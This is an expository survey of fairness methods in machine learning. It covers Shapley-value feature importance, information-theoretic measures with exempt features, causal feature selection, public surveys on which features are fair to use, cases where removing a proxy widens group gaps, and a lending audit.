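Many researchers doubt that a rule for dividing winnings is a good measure of a feature's importance. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a redundant feature changes the shares of all the others. Suppose a lender's approval gap is 10 points with income alone, 10 with area alone and 12 with both. Income and area each get a share of 6 points. If the lender adds school district, which duplicates area, the model and its decisions need not change. But income's share falls to about 4.7 points, and area and district get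 about 3.7 each. A lender that investigates every feature with a share above 5 points would have investigated income and area before adding district, but would investigate none of the three afterward.

The same paper describes a dilemma about how to leave a feature out of an existing model. One approach averages the model's output over the values that usually accompany the remaining features. This can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature predicts one that the model uses. That may help in detecting proxies, but the approach requires a separate distribution for each subset of features. The other approach substitutes values regardless of the remaining features, which can create people who do not exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. A dishonest developer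 can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial ones.

*Feature Importance* (2023) raises a different objection, questioning why the features' shares should add up to the total when features interact. *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021) gives an example in which a model's output is X₁X₂ + X₃ and X₁ has the same distribution in both groups. The Shapley rule divides the bias of the product equally between X₁ and X₂. A method that considers each feature's effect in isolation assigns none of it to X₁. The bias comes from the product, so neither answer is wrong, but they would lead a lender to suspect different features.

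For feature selection, the most damaging criticism may be that useless features get credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that, under one common definition of a subset's value, a feature gets a share of zero only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature. The accuracy shares of Khodadadian and colleagues have a similar weakness, because a feature that merely correlates with a useful one gets part of its credit. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues respond to this problem, and to the amount of computation Shapley values require, by applying five division rules and taking a majority vote on each feature. For one of the five, the Equal Surplus value, the number of calculations grows only in proportion to the number of features.

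Small shares do not prove fairness either. In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) argue that a protected attribute can look unimportant in a model while other features carry the bias. They used SHAP, a popular method for approximating Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that an earlier Shapley decomposition, designed specifically for demographic parity, is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving that parity holds. An auditor still has to compare approval rates directly to see whether they differ.

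## Which group differences a decision may rest on

Comparing approval rates shows whether decisions differ between groups, but some differences come from features that the task requires. For example, firefighters may have to carry people out of burning buildings, so a fire department may test whether applicants can lift a given weight, even though fewer women than men pass. An *exempt feature*, written X_c, is one that a decision may rest on even though it differs between groups. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) calls such features "critical", and other authors call them "admissible".

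The obvious measure of the remaining dependence on group is I(A;Ŷ|X_c), the information the decision gives about group among people with the same exempt features. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can lift the weight, and the department hires everyone who can. The hiring gap is 40 percentage points and I(A;Ŷ) is about 0.12 bits, but I(A;Ŷ|X_c) is zero because everyone with the same test result gets the same decision. Now suppose the department also rejects short applicants, so it hires 72 of the 80 men who pass and 20 of the 40 women. I(A;Ŷ|X_c) rises to about 0.08 bits because the decision now also depends on height, which is not exempt.

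Requiring I(A;Ŷ|X_c) = 0 is the same as requiring demographic parity if no feature is exempt, and any model passes if every feature is exempt. Most cases lie between these extremes, because employers and lenders have reasons to use features that are helpful but not essential. Dutta and colleagues mention an employer that can interview only 10% of applicants when 60% pass the required test, so it has reason to use other features to choose among those who pass.

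### When the conditional measure misleads

Suppose an employer has two equal-sized groups of applicants, A = 0 and A = 1. Half of each group can do the job (N = 1). The exempt feature, X_c, is a test result, but a fault reverses the result for everyone in group 1, so X_c = A XOR N. The employer knows about the fault and corrects those results. It then hires exactly the people who can do the job, so Ŷ = N and the decision is independent of group.

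Yet I(A;Ŷ|X_c) is 1 bit, the largest value possible. The test result is a common effect of group and ability, and conditioning on a common effect can link otherwise unrelated causes. Among people who failed the faulty test, those who can do the job all belong to group 1. Someone who knows an applicant's test result and the decision can therefore work out the applicant's group. The decision on its own carries no information about group, so its unique information about group, the part the test result does not also carry, is zero.

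Unique information is correct here, but it can miss discrimination. Suppose the test works properly and a second employer follows the same rule of reversing group 1's results. This employer discriminates while accepting both groups at the same rate, like the university that admitted high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other, so unique information is again zero. Dutta and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for expensive housing that is shown to white people with high incomes and Black people with low incomes. For the second employer, I(A;Ŷ|X_c) is again 1 bit, which this time correctly indicates discrimination.

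Both employers follow the same rule, and their records show the same pattern. Each of the three variables is equally likely to take either of two values, and any two determine the third. No calculation on those records could therefore show that one employer discriminates and the other does not. Dutta and colleagues prove more generally that no measure using only observed data can both detect discrimination masked by an exempt feature and equal zero whenever group has no causal effect on the decision.

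### Exempt and non-exempt discrimination

Their own measure therefore needs a causal model, which describes how group and all the other causes, U, produce the decision:

Ŷ = h(A,U)

Let the decision h(A,u) depend on a person's group A and on the other causes u, and let W be the list of decisions that group A would receive, one for each possible value of u. Dutta and colleagues define total discrimination as the mutual information I(A;W). It is zero exactly when changing someone's group, with everything else held fixed, never changes the decision. The total is zero for the employer that corrects the faulty test, because W is the same for both groups, and 1 bit for the employer that reverses the sound test, because W differs between them.

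They define the non-exempt part as

Uni(A; W \ X_c) − Uni(A; W \ {X_c, Ŷ})

where Uni(A; W \ B) is the unique information about A that W has and B lacks. The first term is the group information in W that the exempt features do not carry. The second term subtracts whatever remains hidden even from someone who sees both the exempt features and the decision.

With only two groups, the difference equals I(A;Ŷ|X_c) if group has any effect on the decision, because A can then be recovered exactly from W, and it is zero otherwise. An auditor in the two-group case therefore needs the causal model only to rule out false alarms like the one in the corrected test.

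The table adds two more ways of using the faulty test. All values are in bits.

| Hiring rule | Total discrimination | Decision's information about group | The same, given the test result | Unique information in the decision | Non-exempt part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test, corrected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound test, reversed for group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty test, used as it is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
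| Faulty test, hiring anyone whose result contradicts a reliable reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an employer hires only people whose test results contradict their references, and these are exactly the members of group 1. Group affects this decision only through the test, which is exempt, so a measure based on causal paths would classify the disparity as exempt. Dutta and colleagues classify it as non-exempt because the test result alone gives no information about group, and the employer can identify group 1 only by combining the result with the reference.

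If an employer uses the faulty test without correcting it, it hires incapable members of group 1 and rejects capable ones, and the measure counts all of this as exempt. This is because Dutta and colleagues require that nothing count as non-exempt when the decision uses only exempt features. Using the measure therefore means assuming that whoever exempted the test had good reason to.

They also separate visible discrimination, which shows up in I(A;Ŷ), from masked discrimination, which does not. Combining this split with the one between exempt and non-exempt discrimination gives four non-negative components that add up to the total. The visible non-exempt component is the decision's unique information about group, and the visible exempt component is the information that the decision and the exempt features share about group. Whether masking matters depends on which variable does the masking.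 Income masks the discrimination in the housing advertisement, but if a random coin toss decided which group to favour each time, the toss could be a way of preventing discrimination. By default, the measure counts only masking by exempt features, but an analyst can include other variables.

The size of the result is hard to interpret. With two groups, total discrimination is either zero or H(A), no matter how few applicants group membership affects. If the first employer corrected the faulty test for all but one applicant in a million, chosen at random, the non-exempt part would jump from zero to nearly 1 bit. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their properties separate exempt from non-exempt discrimination but do not fix a scale.

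A causal model is rarely available, so training can penalize I(A;Ŷ|X_c) instead, which is safe if influences do not cancel as they do for the corrected test. One simulation involved advertisements for an editorial job that requires good English, with A recording whether someone is a native speaker. The model used an exempt score for online writing and two other features: browsing history, which also differed between the groups, and distance from the job, which did not. Without a penalty, logistic regression weighted the three equally and was 98.5% accurate. A strong penalty on I(A;Ŷ) made the model weight distance nearly 14 times as heavily as writing, and accuracy fell to 70.2%. An equally strong penalty on I(A;Ŷ|X_c) almost eliminated the weight on browsing history and left accuracy at 80.8%, although distance still got more weight than writing. The labels came from past scores that counted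 browsing history, so a model that ignored it was bound to look less accurate.

### Choosing features with independence tests

Dutta and colleagues measure the discrimination in a model. Galhotra and Sattigeri start earlier, with a table of exempt features and a pool of candidates, and ask which candidates are safe to add. Their criterion is *interventional fairness*, which Babak Salimi and colleagues proposed in 2019. For every setting c of the exempt features, every decision y and any two groups a and a′,

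Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_c = c)) = Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_c = c))

The symbol do(X_c = c) means setting X_c to c by intervention, rather than selecting people who happen to have that value. In the fire department example, this means imagining that everyone is given the same lifting result and asking whether sex would still affect hiring. Intervening cuts every causal influence on the exempt features, so any remaining effect of group does not pass through them. It also avoids the corrected test's false alarm, because setting a result creates no association between its causes.

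Nobody can run that experiment on a data set, so the method, called SeqSel, uses tests of conditional independence on ordinary records. It has two rounds:

1. Keep a candidate if it is independent of A, either outright or among people with the same values of some subset of the exempt features.
2. Of the remaining candidates, keep any that is independent of the label Y, given all the exempt features and everything kept in round one.

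SeqSel discards features that fail both rounds. Suppose a bank exempts the length of the loan. If monthly instalments differ by race only because loan lengths do, SeqSel keeps them in round one. If phone-case colour differs by race but has nothing to do with repayment, SeqSel keeps it in round two. ZIP code predicts both race and repayment, so it usually fails both rounds.

Galhotra and Sattigeri prove that the best possible predictor built from the exempt and selected features satisfies interventional fairness. The proof assumes that the given list of exempt features is correct, that the label does not cause any other variable, and that the predictor works the same way after an intervention as before it. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because two influences cancel exactly.

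The faithfulness assumption rules out the XOR case, in which SeqSel would keep both features in round one. A near-XOR pair would satisfy the assumption, but each feature's own link to group might be too weak for a test to detect.

Round two has a separate weakness, which is that Galhotra and Sattigeri's guarantee for its features holds only if the classifier ignores them. An ideal predictor would, because these features are unrelated to repayment once the other features are known, but real models are not ideal. Galhotra and Sattigeri found that several round-two features did influence their trained classifiers, and they count this as an advantage because such features may improve predictions. Since that influence also voids the guarantee, a cautious lender could stop after round one.

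### Testing features in groups

SeqSel tests every candidate separately, and in round one it may have to repeat the test for every subset of the exempt features. GrpSel, a grouped version, first tests all the candidates together and keeps them all if the set is independent of A. Otherwise it splits the set in half at random and tests each half, and so on. With 1,000 candidates of which ten fail, each pass takes on the order of 100 tests instead of 1,000. When most candidates fail, grouping saves no tests. Grouping also does not solve the XOR problem, because even if a joint test detects that two features together reveal A, GrpSel then splits the pair, finds each feature independent of A and keeps both.

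Galhotra and Sattigeri tried both versions on four public data sets, after adding new features made by combining the existing ones:

- **MEPS**, US medical records, with 7,915 people for training and 3,100 for testing. The task was to predict the number of hospital visits, and the protected attribute was race. Arthritis diagnosis was exempt, and a second run also exempted mental health.
- **German Credit**, with 800 applicants for training and 200 for testing. Age was protected and account status exempt.
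- **COMPAS**, with 7,200 defendants. Race was protected, and prior convictions, age and the severity of the charge were exempt.
- **Adult**, the census data. Sex was protected, and working hours, occupation, age and education were exempt.

The table compares the information about group in the labels with that in the decisions, both conditional on the exempt features.

| Data set | In the labels | In GrpSel's decisions | Tests, SeqSel | Tests, GrpSel |
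|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, one exempt feature | 0.015 | 0.0 | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS, two exempt features | 0.014 | 0.0 | 420 | 390 |
| German Credit | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.0 | 257 | 83 |
| Adult | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

The decisions contained less non-exempt information than the labels in every case. Using every feature gave the most accurate classifier but also the largest differences in error rates between groups. Using only the exempt features was fair but much less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel lost little accuracy compared with using every feature. In simulated data, both methods kept error rates equal between groups when the researchers changed how strongly group affected the label, whereas the difference grew by up to 15% with methods that repair the training data.

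### Where the tests go wrong

Passing an independence test does not prove that a feature is independent, because the test can miss a real link when there are few records. Galhotra and Sattigeri treat a feature as independent unless the test rejects independence at a significance threshold, which is 0.01 by default. With 800 records split equally between two groups, an ordinary test at that level would pass a yes/no feature that about half the people have, even if its frequency in the sample differed by 9 percentage points between the groups. Lowering the threshold lets more proxies through, because rejecting a feature then requires stronger evidence.

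Running many tests creates the opposite error, in which a harmless feature looks related to group by chance. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of the protected attribute. GrpSel, which runs fewer tests, dropped fewer than five. These mistakes reduce accuracy. The reported results do not include how often the methods missed a real link, which would make decisions less fair.

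Common effects can also cause errors, even with unlimited data. Suppose the fire department considers using service on a heavy-rescue team as a new feature. Team leaders choose strong people who have trained a lot, and training also makes people stronger, but the department does not record training. Men are stronger on average and so more likely to have served, which means service is not independent of sex. Among people of equal strength, women tend to have trained more and so are more likely to have served, which means service is not independent of sex given strength either. The feature therefore fails round one, even though sex affects it only through strength, which is exempt.

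Galhotra and Sattigeri report that their method missed one safe feature for this reason in a simulated data set of 1,000 variables. They note that finding such features requires data from an actual intervention. The method again errs on the side of caution, discarding a feature it could have kept.

### Selection without a list of exemptions

*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the causal approach to features that arrive one at a time. The method maintains one *Markov blanket* for the label and another for the protected attribute. A Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about its target. The method removes from the label's blanket every feature related to the protected attribute. To recover some accuracy, it then brings back features that had looked redundant only because a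 removed feature carried the same information.

This method treats any feature that is statistically related to the protected attribute as "inadmissible." Nobody has to judge what the task requires, but a fire department would lose its lifting test even if the job requires lifting. The method is therefore more a screen for proxies than a way to respect exemptions.

In tests with logistic regression on five data sets, the average violation of equalized odds fell from 0.22 with all features to 0.10 with the version that brings back only features unrelated to the protected attribute. Deleting only the protected attribute reduced it to 0.15. Average accuracy was 79% with all features, 78.5% without the protected attribute and 75% with the full method. On one data set, the method kept only one of 12 features, and accuracy dropped from 68% to 55%.

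*Fair Feature Selection* (2024) describes a similar method, FairCFS, for data sets whose features are all available from the start. FairCFS also finds Markov blankets for the label and the protected attribute, and uses them to block the flow of sensitive information. On seven data sets, it was fairer than eight other selection methods and about as accurate.

### Asking people which features are fair

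One way to choose the exempt features is to ask the public. In their 2016 survey about predicting reoffending, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table gives the percentage who answered "fair".

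| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Degree of the charge | 85 | 91 | 69 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Age | 44 | 61 | 32 |
| Gender | 26 | 55 | 24 |
| Race | 21 | 42 | 17 |

The researchers scored each set of features by the share of people who considered every feature in it fair. The set used by the most accurate classifier scored only 12%. Most people objected to using age, gender or race. Classifiers without those features reached at most 64.5% accuracy, 3.6 percentage points below the most accurate classifier, while using no features gave 55.6%.

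In a 2018 study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 200 workers about the same features and another 200 about 30 features from records of New York police stops. The police features were used to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon. People again preferred features directly related to the suspected crime, and the loss of accuracy was clearer in the police data. Thirty features have too many subsets to train a classifier on each, so the researchers used a fast approximate search. Where they could also test every subset, the search came close to the best achievable accuracy.

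In both data sets, classifiers that used only widely accepted features also had similar error rates across racial groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that these features happened to share little information with race. They warn that the result may not hold in other data sets, so public approval of a feature is not evidence that it affects groups equally.

A model can also use inputs unfairly even when people approve of them. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) makes this objection to the survey approach, which looks at the inputs and ignores the logic that turns them into a prediction. Few people would accept what the employer does when it reverses a sound test for one group, even though everyone might accept the test as an input.

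### Can people agree on the exemptions?

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed Americans about ten kinds of information that the COMPAS questionnaire collects for bail decisions. The respondents were 196 crowd workers and 380 members of a panel designed to resemble the population. Among the crowd workers, 95% considered the current charges fair to use and 94% the defendant's own criminal history, but they agreed much less about the rest. For example, 46% thought using personality was fair and 44% thought it was unfair. More than half rejected five of the ten kinds of information, including education and the criminal history of friends and family, although none of the ten directly records race or sex. Opinions in the panel varied even more.

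The researchers argue that surveys are useful despite such disagreement. They also asked respondents to rate each feature on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable, private or under the person's control. A single model used these ratings to predict whether a respondent would call a feature fair. For the crowd workers, it was right about 88% of the time, while always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. Relevance mattered most. Respondents therefore seemed to reason in similar ways from different beliefs about the features, and data might eventually resolve some of those differences.

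That hope is weakest for causal methods, because respondents disagreed most about causes, such as whether membership of a protected group leads to a feature. People may also call a feature irrelevant because they already think it unfair. Asking about fairness in the same survey barely changed the ratings overall, but respondents may still have had fairness in mind without being asked.

Judgments of a feature's fairness also vary with politics. In the 2018 study of COMPAS and police data, very conservative workers judged features fairer than very liberal ones did, and learning that a feature increased disparity lowered approval more among liberals. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača and Weller, 2020) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions both affected which features people considered fair. It suggests taking this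 into account when choosing the members of oversight bodies.

Some judgments about which features to use have been fairly stable. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) reports that 91.5% of participants would use criminal history to predict reoffending, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race, the same order as in 2016. But support can change with the purpose. A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), describes a study in which people generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial, but support rose substantially when they learned that this could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. A list of exemptions drawn up before anyone knows the model's effects may therefore lose support once those effects are known.

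People also differ on which features deserve scrutiny. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people chose an average of six features each for assessing the fairness of a credit-rating model. AI experts working with the same German data often choose three: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker.

### Exempt features that carry past discrimination

An exemption can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it. Suppose two groups commit offences at the same rate, but police record 80% of the offences in one and 40% in the other. Members of the first group will have twice as many recorded offences on average. If prior offences are exempt, a model can pass this difference on to its decisions while I(A;Ŷ|X_c) stays at zero. Galhotra and Sattigeri exempted prior convictions in the COMPAS data and observed that the correlation between the exempt features and race affected the fairness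 of the trained classifier.

Exempting a feature also places no limit on how much it may affect a decision, so the measures would not detect excessive reliance on it. In the neighbourhood example, exempting area would permit the bank's entire 60-point approval gap, although the groups' repayment rates differ by only 12 points. A fire department could likewise exempt lifting strength and then set the required weight far above what any rescue involves.

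Dutta and colleagues accept that choosing the exempt features takes knowledge of the field and ethical judgment, and they treat the list as given. They argue that the law already makes such choices. The US Equal Pay Act, for example, permits pay differences that result from merit or seniority. They add that their approach does not use the recorded labels to define fairness, as equalized odds does, so it can still be used when the labels are biased. This helps only if the exempt features are more reliable than the labels, but in criminal justice both may come from the same police records.

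Analysts who are unsure whether to exempt a feature can calculate the measure both ways. For the bank, I(A;Ŷ|X_c) is zero if area is exempt and 0.278 bits if it is not, so the verdict depends entirely on whether lending by area is acceptable, which no independence test can determine.

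## When removing a proxy widens the gap

A lender that decides area is not an acceptable basis for a decision will usually delete it. Deleting a feature can never increase I(X;A), so by the data-processing inequality it can only lower the limit on what decisions reveal about group. The disparity itself can still rise. The usual case for removing a proxy rests on four premises:

- The feature adds to the disparity in the decisions.
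- The remaining features do not take its place.
- People with the same features have the same prospects, whatever their group.
- The label is equally accurate for every group.

### A test score and a perfect proxy

A university wants to admit students who will pass its course. Half of all applicants are able to pass (U = 1) and half are not (U = 0). The two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, are equally large and equally able. The label Y records who passes, so Y = U.

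The university has two features for each applicant, an entrance test score and the type of school attended. Members of group 1 score an extra point because their schools drill pupils for the test, so the score is U + A. Each group attends its own type of school, so school type equals A. There are four equally common kinds of applicants.

| Group | Ability | Score | Decision using score and school | Decision using score alone |
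|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Admit | Admit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Reject | Admit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Admit | Admit |

With both features, the university can subtract A from the score to get U. It then admits exactly the people who will pass, so its accuracy is 100%. The approval gap is zero because half of each group will pass.

Suppose the university screens for proxies, finds that school type reveals group perfectly, and removes it. An applicant with a score of 1 is then equally likely to be an able member of group 0 or an unable member of group 1. Any decision the university makes about these applicants will be wrong for half of them, so its accuracy falls to 75%. If it admits them all, it takes all of group 1 and half of group 0. If it rejects them all, it takes half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. The gap in admission rates is 50 percentage points in both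 cases, and remains so if the university admits a random share of these applicants.

Removing the proxy lowers I(X;A), the upper bound on I(Ŷ;A), from 1 bit to 0.5, but raises I(Ŷ;A) itself from 0 to about 0.31 bits. The rule in the table also violates equalized odds, because the university admits every unable member of group 1 and no unable member of group 0.

School type reduced the disparity because it let the university correct a score that favoured group 1. A weaker proxy would also have reduced it, but by less. If only 80% of each group attended its usual type of school, regardless of ability, the best rule using both features would be 90% accurate and have a gap of 20 points. Removing school type would still widen the gap to 50 points.

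Most of the selection methods described so far would remove this feature. A screen based on I(X;A) flags it at any threshold. A score that subtracts a group penalty from predictive value is negative for it, because on its own the feature carries no information about who passes and a full bit about group membership.

The discrimination coefficient of Khodadadian and colleagues does not flag school type. One factor in the coefficient is the information about the label that the features and A both provide, which can never exceed I(Y;A). Here I(Y;A) is zero, so the coefficient is zero for school type, for the score and for the two together. It stays at zero after school type is removed, when the gap is 50 points. A rule that keeps only features with a positive combined score would still drop school type, because its accuracy share is also zero. That share measures what a feature adds for someone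 who already knows A. The example lies outside their causal assumptions, because they assume that the features help to produce the label, while here ability produces both the label and the score.

Drop-one analysis does catch the mistake. A university that retrained without school type and compared the two models would see accuracy fall and the gap widen.

### What takes the feature's place

Removal can also fail because another feature duplicates the removed one or several combine to replace it. Removing a relevant feature can even create a reason to use a replacement that was not used before. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study this with a model in which applicants' true productivity depends on their features and not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that its share of applicants falls as productivity rises. A decision-maker simplifies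 by ignoring some features and assigns each applicant the average productivity of everyone with the same remaining features.

Their own example has two yes/no features, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the two groups are equally large. In the advantaged group, 90% of applicants have a degree and 80% have a certificate. In the disadvantaged group, 10% have a degree and 20% have a certificate. The two qualifications are independent within each group, and applicants with both are far more productive than anyone else. An employer has jobs for 37% of the applicants, which is the share with both qualifications.

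| Hiring rule | Hires with both qualifications | Hires from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Use degree and certificate | 100% | 2.7% |
| Use degree only | 74% | 10% |
| Use degree only, but first hire disadvantaged applicants with both | 74.2% | 10.6% |
| Use degree and group | 80% | 0% |

Group membership is useless to the employer when it can see both qualifications, but becomes informative when it ignores the certificate, because 80% of advantaged degree-holders have a certificate and only 20% of disadvantaged ones do. An employer that cares only about productivity then has a reason to prefer the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, in their model, whenever a simplification ignores group and averages together people of different productivity, adding group membership makes the selection more productive and less favourable to the disadvantaged group. A lender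 barred from using group membership has the same incentive to use proxies for it.

Laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records may be an example of how removing a proxy can widen a gap. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where such laws took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see a criminal record relied more on race.

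Their other main result is that for every simplification of this kind, there is another rule that does at least as well on both productivity and the disadvantaged group's share, whatever the number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places. But in the table, hiring on the degree alone takes more people from the disadvantaged group than hiring on both qualifications, so using more features is not always fairer. The rule that improves on hiring by degree alone, in the third row, uses group membership to move some disadvantaged applicants to the front of the queue, which a lender may not be allowed to do. The theorem also does not cover removing a feature that has no bearing on productivity.

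Some lenders will remove proxies and then penalize the approval gap in training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examine methods that use A during training but not when making decisions. To equalize approval rates, such a model has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group. If the features reveal A completely, a flexible enough model will reconstruct it and act as though A were an input. If they reveal it only partly, the model will favour some people who resemble the group but don't belong to it.

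In one simulation, a company had always hired on work experience alone. On average, men had about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalize hiring rates nearly did so by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the company would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the company would have rejected.

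A second test used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including five for women whose other features resembled men's.

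Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, the most accurate rule ranks people within each group and uses a separate cutoff for each. A model that doesn't use A can at best match that rule. In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constrained model raised this to 77.6%, its maximum. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. On four of five public data sets, separate cutoffs reached approximate parity at the constrained model's accuracy. But they use group membership openly, and American lenders would have to defend them against a charge of disparate treatment.

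These results matter for removing proxies because the penalty rewards a model for inferring group from whatever features are left. If a lender has already removed the strongest proxies, the model's inferences will be less accurate, and it will treat more people as members of the wrong group. Generali Lince and colleagues note that the best prediction under demographic parity without access to A depends on implicitly inferring A. Explicitly estimating each person's group, and then correcting as though the estimate were true, generally fails. In their demonstration, the gap between the groups' predictions remained after this correction.

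### When the same record means different things

In the university example, a score of 1 means that a member of group 0 will pass and a member of group 1 will fail. The premise that people with the same features have the same prospects, or I(Y;A|X) = 0, held until the university removed school type. Removing it raised I(Y;A|X) to half a bit.

Some economists conclude that a model should use every predictive variable, including race. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should change what an institution does with its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not how it makes them. In the paper's college admissions data, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general economic model and likewise find that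 a preference for equity alone is no reason to change how information is extracted from data. These arguments assume that the institution is willing and legally able to act on its preference. An institution that applies a single cutoff to a more accurate model's predictions may approve fewer people from a disadvantaged group.

An audit of an American online lending platform shows how this can happen. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019. The platform's model set approvals and prices automatically, without using race or sex. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from surname and address, and sex from first name.

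The audit compares the lender's profits across groups. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A high return from one group suggests that the lender is overcharging that group relative to its risk, and a low return suggests undercharging. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively favourable terms.

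Coots and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the platform's lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers, and neither fit the evidence. The platform deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, so it could have earned less from these borrowers because they were safer. But they were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's return targets for them were among the highest. They could also have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but the pattern was the same when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

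The study traces the differences at least partly to miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features, again without race or sex. This model clearly underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The evidence about the platform's own model is indirect but consistent with these results. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

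Nobody knows why people from different groups had different risks when their records were the same. Coots and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them through a bad month, which none of the permitted variables measures.

Adding estimated race and sex to the reconstructed model corrected the miscalibration. Overall predictive power hardly changed (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender that monitored only overall performance would probably not have noticed the problem. But approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

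Leaving out race and sex therefore had opposite effects on two legally protected groups. Women paid more than their risk justified, while Black borrowers paid less than their risk justified and got more approvals than an accurate model would have given them. Whether exclusion made lending fairer to Black borrowers depends on whether one judges fairness by approval rates or by the prices that people of equal risk pay. Coots and colleagues use the second standard, which they take from American case law on lending.

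The audit covers one lender, and its main results concern the prices of loans the platform made, so they cannot show whether it wrongly refused people. Coots and colleagues think that using estimated race may have led them to understate the disparities, though Xin and colleagues found that the error can go in either direction. Coots and colleagues also cite other studies that found the same kind of miscalibration in consumer credit scores, which underestimate risk for Black borrowers.

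### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the label is accurate. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a misleading label. A commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

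With a biased label, removing a proxy can do more good than the lender's own tests suggest. Suppose the university's test is fair, so the score equals U, and school type still equals A. This time the examiners wrongly fail 60% of the able students from group 0. A model trained on these results with both features gives high scorers from group 0 only a 40% chance of passing, so it admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. Without school type, it gives all high scorers a 70% chance and admits every able applicant from both groups. The gap in admission rates falls from 50 points to zero.

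Accuracy rises from 75% to 100% when measured against true ability, but falls from 90% to 85% when measured against the recorded results. A university relying on the recorded results would think it had given up accuracy for fairness.

The same records would arise if the examiners were right and the test was too easy on group 0. The loss of accuracy would then be real, and most of the extra students from group 0 would fail the course. The university cannot determine which explanation is true from the scores, schools and results alone. It would have to find out how the examiners mark.

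When Ceccon and colleagues changed the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable, the gap between groups grew most where the features predicted group membership well. The table shows the results for all eight combinations of dataset and attribute, including those from a milder version that changed only 20% of those labels. The gap is how much more often, in percentage points, a model recognized favourable cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.

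| Data and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, labels unaltered | Gap, 20% altered | Gap, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult census, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime in communities, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
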